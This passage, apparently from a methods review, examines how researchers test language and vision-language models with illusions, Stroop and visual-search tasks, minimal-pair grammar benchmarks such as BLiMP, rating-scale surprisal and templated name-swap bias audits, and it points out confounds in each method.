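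Watanabe also varied the question in eight steps, from one that included a false statement about the figure to one that gave the true answer. Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line is actually longer, or an equivalent question. When asked how the figure looks, both models gave the illusion answer in 71–89% of cases, even after the prompt had stated the truth. The wording "Even so, which line looks longer?" discourages the answer "same", so D is a better measure here. D was 0.85 for Sonnet with reasoning but only 0.55 for Haiku without it.

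Correct answers about the physical facts do not prove that the models measured anything. Watanabe put real 10% differences only in the controls, so a model could get every Müller-Lyer figure right by remembering that the lines are equal. GPT-5's failures on the altered displays show that a model can answer from memory in this way.

Telling a model to rely on vision may not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on size illusions rose by 64 percentage points for altered displays but fell by 84 for the originals. They interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis, but a model that merely switched from answering "same" to "different" would produce much the same result.

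### An unfamiliar illusion

Another way to reduce recall is to use a display that few people have written about, such as the Watanabe illusion. It shows a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but most people choose one nearer the middle. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom (*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*).

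| | Average answer from the top (correct: 1) | Average answer from the bottom (correct: 11) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models share the human bias, but the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every mistake is in the same direction. Random guessing would give an average answer of 6 to both questions. Sonnet's answers to the two questions also indicate different dots, since the fourth from the bottom is the eighth from the top. It may have favoured numbers around four whichever way it counted. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with the correct dot in the middle.

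They then examined Qwen2.5-VL-32B's vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into activations for the language model. They drew lines at 17 angles in four conditions, which varied the line's length and whether it had a circle, and trained linear probes on the resulting 68 images. The probes' average error was 2.2 degrees for the angle and 0.71 dots for the correct dot. The model's answers to the original image were off by 4.22 dots from the top and 5.60 from the bottom.

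This is good evidence that the encoder retains the angle, though the test was easy. Each probe was tested on one image after training on the other 67, three of which had the same angle as the test image. Leaving out all four images with that angle would have been a stricter test. The dot result is harder to interpret, because the probe itself may have learned to convert angles into dots. The language model could have received the angle but failed to extend the line.

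To find where the answer changed, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. When they started the answer with "The line would hit the", the digit 1 briefly led in the middle layers, and 5 replaced it later. They conclude that the model finds the correct dot and then overrides it. However, 1 also rose in the middle layers when the answer began "The topmost dot is the", which requires no judgment about the line. Because the test used a single image whose correct answer is 1, the middle layers could favor that digit by default. Images with correct answers of 3 or 8 would show whether the digit they favor depends on the line.

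Most changes to the prompt had little effect on Qwen's answers. The average answer stayed between about 5 and 6.5 when the prompt named the illusion, asked the model to ignore prior knowledge, or included any of 390 descriptions of an observer or scene. It came close to 1 only when the prompt stated the correct answer, which the model may have just repeated.

In a separate naming test, none of the four models identified the illusion in 80 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always named three classic illusions, so their failure suggests that the display was unfamiliar to them. Qwen's failure is weaker evidence of this, because Qwen named the classic illusions in only 4 of 60 attempts.

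### The Stroop conflict

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour. This is a cue conflict like the one between shape and texture, but the question specifies which cue to report.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures of ten colour words, each printed in ten inks. The word matches the ink in 10 pictures and conflicts with it in 90. The study tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, which score how well captions fit a picture, and six models that write answers. Given ten captions such as "The text is written in red color", CLIP chose the correct ink for 20% of the conflicting pictures and SigLIP-2 for about 6%. When the captions were about the printed word instead, both models almost always identified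 it.

The researchers then varied the size, weight and contrast of the letters and used a slightly different scoring rule to record whether CLIP's answer matched the word or the ink. Weight made little difference. The table covers only pictures in which the word and the ink conflict, so the figures for size are recalculated without the matching pictures.

| Lettering | Matched the word | Matched the ink |
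|---|---|---|
| 48 point | 97% | 3% |
| 72 point | 94% | 6% |
| 90 point, high contrast | 88% | 12% |
| 108 point, partly outside the picture | 74% | 26% |
| Medium contrast | 83% | 17% |
| Low contrast | 68% | 32% |
| Letters the same colour as the background | 0% | 100% |

CLIP's answers match the written word as long as it is legible. However, the contrast results may overstate the role of legibility. CLIP could identify the ink colour of invisible letters only if that colour filled the background, so lowering the contrast probably also increased the coloured area.

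Two controls with meaningless words help explain the bias. When the researchers replaced the colour words with strings such as GRIV, CLIP identified the ink colour correctly in about 78% of cases, so it encodes colour. When they printed "zarp" and added it to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It seems to match the letters in the picture to the same letters in a caption. People's difficulty with the Stroop task has a different source, since they don't mistake an unknown word for a colour.

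For models that write answers, results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink color for 31% of conflicting pictures when told to ignore the written word, but for 60% when given a shorter question that did not mention the word. Across nine other wordings, its overall accuracy ranged from 24%, for a question that began "Ink color only", to 97%, for one that asked for "the color of the letters". A researcher who used only one wording could therefore report almost any level of interference.

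Teker and colleagues also edited CLIP's representation of the picture directly. When they replaced the average pattern for one word with the average pattern for another, the new word's caption fit better than the old word's caption in every case. The same edit worked for ink colours in only 37% of cases. The word patterns were about twice as large as the colour patterns, but doubling the size of the colour edits did not help. The patterns for different colours were very similar, so exchanging them changed little. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have isolated colour, so their result does not show that CLIP cannot use it.

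### Visual search and reasoning tokens

People find a red T among 31 black Ts about as quickly as among three. If the other letters are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each additional letter lengthens the search. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between easy and hard searches in advanced vision-language models.

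In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) showed models 400 displays of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, half of which had no target, and used the number of reasoning tokens in place of reaction time. On easy searches, the number of tokens hardly changed with the number of letters. On hard searches with a target, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each additional letter. Its average token count correlated with people's reaction times at 0.73 across the 16 combinations of search type, number of letters and presence of a target.

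Each additional letter took people about 9 milliseconds longer to search when the target was present and 26 when it was absent, presumably because they had to check more letters before giving up. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, writing 5.0 more tokens per additional letter with a target and 2.9 without. Wick considers this reversal characteristic of the models, but when GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, each additional letter added 3.8 tokens with a target and 12.5 without, the same order as in people.

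Reasoning token counts might reflect a tendency to write more about crowded pictures. The easy searches are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because their displays were just as crowded. Wick also blurred the hard displays, and GPT-5.5 did not use more tokens until the letters were badly degraded, so difficulty making out small letters probably doesn't explain the token counts.

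Models can search a display without writing out the search. Claude Opus 4.8 found the black T among black Ls, or correctly reported that it was missing, in every display while producing only three or four tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 90% of hard searches with 32 letters with reasoning off and 98% with it on, a difference of four displays out of 50. Much of the search must happen in processing that the token count does not measure.

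The same question arises with written problems. Hu and Wang (2026) describe a dispute in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. De Varda and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took to solve the same problems. Vankov and colleagues objected that models write long passages even for 2 + 2, which suggests that the length reflects a learned style. Hu and Wang varied the reasoning setting of two models and found that the correlations with human times barely changed. For arithmetic, however, the setting also barely changed the number of tokens, so varying it could not test the learned-style explanation.

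Their comparison of arithmetic problems is more informative. People took longer over sums written in digits when they required carrying, and the larger model wrote more tokens for them. The extra tokens are evidence against a fixed style, but carrying also adds a step to write down. Problem length is another confound. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), problem length correlated at 0.67 with human reaction time, so the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models.

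*Performative Thinking?* (2025) supports the idea that the length of a model's reasoning is a learned habit. The model wrote longer reasoning for more complex mazes when the mazes were similar to those in its training data, but this relationship disappeared for less familiar mazes. The number of tokens a model writes can therefore depend on its training and settings as well as the difficulty of the task. To test whether the writing contributes to visual search, a researcher could limit the number of tokens and see whether accuracy falls more sharply as the display becomes more crowded than it does without the limit.

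### Stevens's power law

Other experiments ask people to judge magnitudes. In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens had people assign numbers to stimuli such as tones of different loudness and found that the answers roughly followed a power law:

judged magnitude = k × (physical magnitude)^a

If the exponent a is 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the judgment. If a is 0.88, doubling the stimulus multiplies the judgment by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. If a is negative, the judgment falls as the stimulus increases.

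Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, tested 12 visual properties with 48 pairs of images each, or 576 judgments in total. GPT-5.5 gave the first image a number, then judged the second on the same scale. The power-law analysis excluded slope. The exponents were between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, area, angle and the number of lines in a texture, 0.94 for the number of dots, and about 0.88 for luminance and the number of spikes on a shape. For three colour scales, they were between −0.75 and −0.53.

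An exponent near 1 does not show how GPT-5.5 reached its answers. The prompts asked it to explain its reasoning and, for angles, to answer in degrees. It could have estimated a circle's radius in pixels and calculated the area, whereas Stevens wanted people's immediate impressions. The exponent also does not measure accuracy. Two observers can have the same exponent even if one's judgments are far more scattered. Yang and Chen also fitted ratios of judgments, which cancels the constant k.

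The negative exponents partly reflect how the scales were numbered. Lighter grey squares had higher physical values in the luminance test but lower ones in the grey colour scale. GPT-5.5 tended to give lighter squares higher numbers in both cases, so its exponent was positive for luminance and negative for the colour scale. For a scale running from blue through pink to yellow, it seems to have used the angle of each hue on a colour wheel. Those numbers jump where the wheel passes from 360 degrees to 0, so no single exponent can describe the curve.

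### Human-like curves and human-like mechanisms

When people and models make more errors on the same displays, they may be processing the displays in the same way, or those displays may be harder for almost any observer. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,250 people and three models identical searches for a plain yellow square or cube among as many as 256 items. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. But the models made different mistakes from people, which an average error rate doesn't show. When the models looked for a plain yellow item among textured yellow ones in the largest displays, they missed about half the targets but almost never reported one that was absent. In another search, they tended to say that a target was present whether or not it was. People took longer on displays without a target and answered them more accurately than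 displays with one.

Zhang and colleagues note that psychologists have long attributed the steeper rise in people's reaction times when a target is absent to checking items one at a time, but that a limited-capacity process examining all items at once could also produce it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) likewise notes that a correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times does not establish that a model and a person use the same algorithm. A human-like curve is therefore a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but finding one requires testing conditions in which the possible mechanisms predict different results, or intervening on the model itself.

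## Minimal pairs of sentences

Models that answer in words often respond differently when a researcher rewords the question. Researchers can avoid the question altogether, because a language model gives every sentence a probability. They compare a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, usually one grammatical and one not:

- The sisters who met Cheryl bake.
- The sisters who met Cheryl bakes.

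The verb has to agree with "sisters", but the nearest noun is the singular "Cheryl". Linguists call such a noun an attractor, because a speaker or model that relies on nearby words tends to make the verb agree with it. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence in the pair and counts the model as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable.

Both sentences begin with the same five words, which contribute the same factor to each string probability. Leaving aside the full stop, the comparison therefore depends only on the verb:

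P(… bake) / P(… bakes) = P(bake | The sisters who met Cheryl) / P(bakes | The sisters who met Cheryl)

If the model gives "bake" a probability of 0.004 and "bakes" 0.001, the ratio is 4 and the model counts as correct, even though both probabilities are low.

### From Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) made pairs by taking sentences from Wikipedia and changing the number of the verb. This works for agreement but not for most other rules of grammar. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, added tests of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and of words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context. They generated their sentences from a vocabulary of fewer than 200 words.

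*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each testing one contrast. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The vocabulary lists properties of each word, such as whether a noun is singular and whether a verb takes an object, so the program can produce "Rachelle had bought that chair" and its partner "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

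GPT-2, the best of the four models in the original study, was correct on 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people. A model that predicted each word from only the previous four scored 61.2%. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 was 22 percentage points less accurate with an attractor than without one.

Passing one set of minimal pairs does not show that a model has the concept the set tests. In English, a verb's object has to be missing after "what" ("Brett knew what many waiters find") and present after "that". All the models in the study did fairly well when the ungrammatical sentence had "what" and an object, but failed when it had "that" and no object. A preference for the word "that" would produce this pattern. The pattern is visible only when the sets are compared, which is the advantage of a factorial design.

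*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

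### Why the message cancels

A sentence can be grammatical and very improbable, as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was when he published it in 1957. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why probabilities can reveal something about grammar anyway. They suppose that a writer has a message m and either words it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over every way of producing it:

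P(s) = Σₘ Σ₉ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the second sum runs over the two values of g. They then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, errors have a small probability ε that varies little between messages, and a writer who makes an error can make any of K different ones. Nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability then comes from its own message. Its ungrammatical partner needs the same message and one particular error:

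P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ P(m) × ε/K

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log(K/ε)

P(m) appears in the first two lines and cancels in the third, which leaves only how much the error lowers the sentence's probability. Strictly, this describes the text that people write, and it applies to a language model only to the extent that the model has learned the probabilities of that text.

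Suppose that ε is 0.01 and K is 10, so an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is much more probable than the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence with the rare message, so comparing across rows would give the wrong answer.

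### The moon emerges

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight strings, made by combining "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon much more often than about several, and this difference outweighed the effect of the grammatical error on the probability.

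The example also shows that two strings can differ by a single word without having the same message. "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moons emerge", so Hu and colleagues' count of minimal pairs includes these two. But it is also one error away from "The moon emerges". Its probability therefore comes from both messages:

P(The moon emerge) ≈ (ε/K) × [P(one moon) + P(several moons)]

If the message about one moon is more than about K/ε times as probable as the message about several, the ungrammatical sentence is more probable than the grammatical one. The derivation assumes that neighbouring messages add about the same proportion to the ungrammatical sentence's probability in every pair, which is doubtful here.

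A researcher can reduce this problem by keeping the noun and changing the verb. "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" both contain the improbable word "moons", which lowers both probabilities equally. If the noun has to change, the researcher can compare only the verb's probability, checking whether "emerge" is more probable after "The moons" than after "The moon".

Scoring only the verb also excludes the effect of later words. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" even if it did not favour "are" after "The cats", because "numerous" is much more likely after "are". They found that the methods gave similar results on average. But one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences, so the choice of method can matter for a particular model and rule.

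### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using a smaller and a larger model for each language.

If the sentences in a pair share a message, their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs. They were, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more, as measured by a separate network that represents sentences as lists of numbers. This is only weak support for the theory, because the sentences in a pair also share most of their words. A model that used only word frequencies would produce a strong correlation too.

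The second prediction is that the difference in log probability within a pair correlates with the difference in people's acceptability ratings. This is a better test, because word frequencies alone would predict little about how bad an error sounds. The two differences were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the meanings diverged, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. The Chinese dataset was much smaller, with 213 pairs.

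The third prediction is that if probability depends on the message as well as the grammar, it should do poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are pooled rather than paired. Hu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. They tried raw probability and four adjusted versions, and none exceeded 75%. On matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, so the advantage of matching over the best adjusted score is modest.

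### A single threshold

The third prediction answers an objection by Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024). A speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without comparing it with a correct version, so a model that needs the comparison, they argue, already differs from people. They also argue that if string probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

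In the invented numbers above, every error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, yet no probability threshold puts both grammatical sentences above both ungrammatical ones. Length also causes this problem. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as they get longer, so any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. The lack of such a threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned grammar.

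The reply does not show that a model can do what the speaker does. A model that passes the paired test favours the grammatical wording when the experimenter has held the message constant, but it might have no representation of grammaticality that applies to a single sentence. A researcher could look for one by training a linear probe on the activations for single sentences, then testing it on kinds of error absent from its training set.

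Hu and colleagues also argue that a fair test has to suit its subject, so a squirrel's intelligence shouldn't be judged with a Rubik's cube. This is a good reason to test models with pairs, but it is less relevant to the narrower question of whether models and people judge sentences in the same way.

### Asking the model

Asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests more than its knowledge of grammar, because a correct answer also requires the model to know what "grammatical" means and to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English equally well and still be unable to answer.

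White and Arase (2026) compared string probability with yes-or-no questions in *FreqBLiMP*. For the questions, they asked whether each sentence was acceptable and counted a model as correct if "Yes" had a higher share of the probability for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. On sentences with common words, the small model Gemma-4-E4B was correct on 78.3% of pairs by string probability but only 56.4% by questions. The pairs were the same, so the question itself must have caused the difference.

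Other experiments in English and Chinese have found yes-or-no probabilities more accurate than string probability. White and Arase also used the yes-or-no scores to identify the rules most affected by rare words, because string probability depends more on how common or natural the wording is.

### Length and word frequency

BLiMP matches the two sentences in each pair for length and word frequency. A researcher who compares the probabilities of unrelated sentences with human ratings has to correct for these properties instead. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR):

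SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log probability and ℓ is its length in tokens. The term u is the log probability the sentence would have if every token were drawn independently according to its frequency, so it is lower for sentences with rarer words.

In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is the right amount of correction. They used

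score = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

and chose β and γ separately for each model to fit people's ratings of 1,450 sentences. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0.

As an invented example, suppose two equally acceptable sentences have eight tokens each. The first has p = −40 and u = −70, and the second, which has rarer words, has p = −46 and u = −80. Their SLOR scores are 3.75 and 4.25, so the sentence with rarer words now scores higher. The rarer words lowered u by 10 but p by only 6, because the model could partly predict them from the context. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0, both sentences score 0.25.

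The best value of β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrected too much for frequency. The best value was generally lower for larger models, which were better at predicting rare words in context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare overall but much less surprising in a scientific article. Dividing by length also overcorrected, raising the scores of long sentences too much. The fitted scores correlated better with human ratings than SLOR did, by as much as 0.17, and the gain was greater for larger models. Using SLOR for every model could therefore underestimate how closely the larger models' scores match human ratings.

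Matched pairs avoid most of this problem. White and Arase regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones at most about once per six million. As the words became rarer, the log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell steadily. But the accuracy of the seven models that had no further training for conversation fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from the common to the very rare set. The rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in each pair, so most of the effect cancelled out.

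The remaining losses were largest for rules that depend on knowing a particular word. One pair contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". Only the first is grammatical, because "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. A person who had never seen "loll" could understand the passive and still get this wrong. Accuracy held steady or sometimes improved on agreement, which word endings usually make visible.

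The earlier *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) was less favourable. It found that tests of agreement relied on a small group of hand-chosen verbs, and that models still struggled with unlikely verbs. Its models were older, which may explain the difference. The two studies also varied slightly different factors, since a verb can be common in general but unlikely in a particular sentence.

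### Preceding context

BLiMP presents each sentence alone, although people and models usually process sentences within a longer text. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) tests whether this matters by putting the same text before both sentences in a pair. The added text consists of either acceptable or unacceptable sentences, and its length is gradually increased. Its probability is the same for both sentences in the pair, so it cancels when they are compared. If the model's preference changes, the context must have affected how it processed the sentences after it.

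Models' preferences between the sentences in a pair did not always hold when context was added. People's judgements also depend on context. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), people's acceptability ratings fell within a narrower range when the sentences appeared within a document. A change in a model's scores is therefore not necessarily a failure of grammar, and a comparison between models and people should give both the same context.

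### Wrong labels

The paired test also assumes that people prefer the sentence labelled as grammatical. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set, and the majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of these pairs. The labels for the other 995 pairs in each set depend on the template alone.

Human judges are expensive, so some researchers would like to use language models to check the labels. Tang and Qu tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026). They used 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 human judgements each. For 19 of the pairs, at most half of the judges had chosen the intended sentence. Three language models then checked the pairs, either by choosing the more natural sentence or by rating each sentence on its own.

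| Who checked the BLiMP labels | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Language models rating each sentence | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

The high agreement in the third row is misleading, because a checker that approved every label would agree with people on about 94.5% of the pairs and catch no bad labels. For example, half of the human judges did not prefer "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from", but none of the language models flagged the pair. Only 19 labels were rejected, so 9 to 20% means roughly two to four pairs, 47% means about nine, and the exact percentages are uncertain. The models that rated sentences individually caught about as many bad labels as one person did, but they also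 flagged many pairs whose labels people supported.

Other language models were also less accurate on the pairs that caused those false alarms. Tang and Qu tested ten of them on BLiMP and a similar collection in Quebec French. Their main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models were 18.9 points less accurate on the flagged pairs than on the rest. The difference was 15.7 points for BLiMP alone, based on 23 flagged pairs, and 13.4 points in a later test in Dutch.

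Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Cleaning a benchmark this way would raise scores partly by removing valid pairs that the models get wrong. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the cleaning mainly distorts absolute scores.

Part of the 18.9 points comes from pairs that are hard for any judge. When a single person flagged a pair that most other people supported, the models also did worse on it, by 13.7 points on average. In a comparable analysis, the gap for Gemini's flags was 5.8 points larger. This extra gap is better evidence than the full 18.9 points that language models share preferences that people do not. In Dutch, the corresponding difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

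Researchers have built similar collections in many other languages, with different amounts of human checking. One of the largest, MultiBLiMP, covers 101 languages but has no human validation. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) had at least 50 native Romanian speakers judge each of their hand-written pairs. The majority chose the intended sentence in 487 of the 488 comparisons between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

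Popa and colleagues then used Claude Opus 5.5 to help write 6,000 more pairs and kept the 5,942 that human annotators accepted. All four existing language models they tested did better on these than on the hand-written pairs, with EuroLLM, for instance, rising from 82% to 91%. Both sets cover the same 50 grammatical phenomena in similar proportions, so a different mix of rules probably doesn't explain the rise. Sentences written by one language model may be easier for others, but most of the small models that Popa and colleagues trained from scratch did slightly worse on the generated pairs.

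### From two sentences to a scale

A minimal pair produces one choice between two strings. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, compares several possible endings instead. The prompt describes a rating scale and stops just before the number. Katz then calculates the surprisal of each number:

surprisal(x) = −log P(x | prompt)

A probable number has a low surprisal. Plotting surprisal against the numbers from 1 to 9 gives a curve, and its lowest point is the model's rating. The shape also shows how concentrated the probabilities are. After rescaling them to add up to 1, Katz summarises their spread as entropy:

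H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

On a five-point scale, the entropy H is 0 if one rating has all the probability and about 1.61 if all five are equally likely, using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, H is about 1.24. Two models can therefore give the same rating with very different certainty. A two-way choice doesn't show this unless the researcher also reports the difference in log probability.

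In one experiment, four Qwen2.5 models rated how ecological and how technological a word was in a given sentence. For a garden bug, the curves of the two 14-billion-parameter models were lowest at high ecological ratings and low technological ones. For a software bug, the pattern reversed. Across 90 items, these two models' ratings differed from the expected ratings by about 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.95 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Katz alone assigned the expected ratings, so these differences measure how far the models disagreed with one person.

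Katz also varied the context in three steps. Given only "The virus was detected", the larger models rated "virus" as fairly ecological and not at all technological, which is reasonable because most readers might think of a disease. When the sentence mentioned a computer virus that corrupted files, their technological rating rose to 9. The surprisal curve's horizontal axis shows possible answers instead of levels of a factor, so the curve is not a tuning curve. Plotting its lowest point against the amount of context would produce a tuning curve, although Katz's sentences also became longer and changed in wording.

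The method can also compare two answers to the same question. Katz asked models whether each of 100 statements expressed a causal relationship and compared the surprisal of answers such as "True" and "False". The best model averaged 77.2% accuracy, but 63 of the statements were not causal, so always answering "False" would have scored 63%.

Unlike minimal pairs, rating scales require the model to understand a question and a scale. The model may also favour certain numbers whatever the question. The smallest model rated both kinds of bug as 1 on every scale, which could mean that it did not distinguish them or that it favoured the digit 1. Katz could test this by reversing the scale so that 1 means "extremely technological". The lowest point of the curve for a software bug should then move to the other end if it depends on the word's meaning, and stay at 1 if it depends on the digit.

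## Templated prompts that change one detail

A minimal pair tests which of two sentences a model gives a higher probability. Researchers can also write a task, such as deciding on a loan or solving a sum, as a template, fill in one detail with different words, and compare the model's answers.

The effect of changing a detail, such as a name, is the average difference in output between the two ways of filling in the template. The output can be a rating, the share of "yes" answers or the probability of "yes".

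The difference can vary with the pair of names and, as in the earlier example of five templates, with the template.

### Name swaps and audit studies

In an audit study, social scientists send employers or landlords applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, then compare the acceptance rates. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is a well-known example. Researchers can give a language model the same résumé under two names in separate runs, whereas an employer who received both versions would notice the duplication.

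In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 96 templates for decisions such as granting a visa or making a job offer, and kept 70 of them. Each had slots for age, race and gender, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Filling the slots with nine ages, five races and three genders gave 135 combinations per template, or 9,450 prompts in total.

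For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Their discrimination score is the difference from the log odds for a white man aged 60. A score of 1 would raise a probability from 50% to 73%. They used a mixed-effects model that let the effect of each characteristic vary across the 70 questions.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and younger people over those above 60. Rewriting the templates in six styles, including a bulleted list and a sloppy version with typing errors, did not change the direction of the effects, although emotional wording made them larger.

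The result for age is harder to interpret because age can be a legitimate consideration in some of the decisions, such as organ transplants and enlistment. The ages ran from 20 to 100, and a lower probability of "yes" for a 100-year-old recruit isn't necessarily discrimination.

### What changes with a name

Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the labels for race and gender with names such as Jalen Washington. The effects of race and gender became much smaller, though they remained significant for every group except Black people. Claude may have inferred race less reliably from names, or it may have reacted to the explicit mention of race. Asking it to guess each person's race from the name would help separate these explanations.

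Changing a name also changes several factors at once. "Jalen" suggests a man, probably a young one, and may suggest his ethnicity and his family's income. The name is also rarer in text than "Greg", and rare names are more likely to be several tokens long. If a model treated people with rare names differently, a name-swap test could make this look like racial bias. Stating the person's age in the prompt only partly helps, because an 80-year-old Jalen would be unusual.

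Researchers can match names for frequency and number of tokens, as psycholinguists match words, and use many names for each group. Social class is harder to control because it is linked to ethnicity, so researchers need a factorial design, with names that suggest different classes within each ethnic group. Swapping two names from the same group provides a baseline. If a model treats Greg and Brad as differently as it treats Greg and Jamal, the second difference is poor evidence of racial bias.

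### Rewording the template

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh manually reworded templates from earlier bias tests without changing their essential content. They tested RoBERTa, a small language model, on four tasks.

In one task, RoBERTa judged whether sentences were positive, and the researchers compared its results for sentences about men and women. They then reworded the templates, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template. A significant difference disappeared in nine of these, appeared in three and reversed direction in one.

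These results are more consistent than they may seem. Sentences about men still had significantly higher scores in 28 of the 40 rewordings, and a small change in the size of an effect can change whether it is significant. A single template could have been misleading, though an average over many would have been fairly informative.

The results varied more in a task where RoBERTa filled in a blank. The table shows the percentage of traits that the model associated more with male words than with female ones.

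| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |

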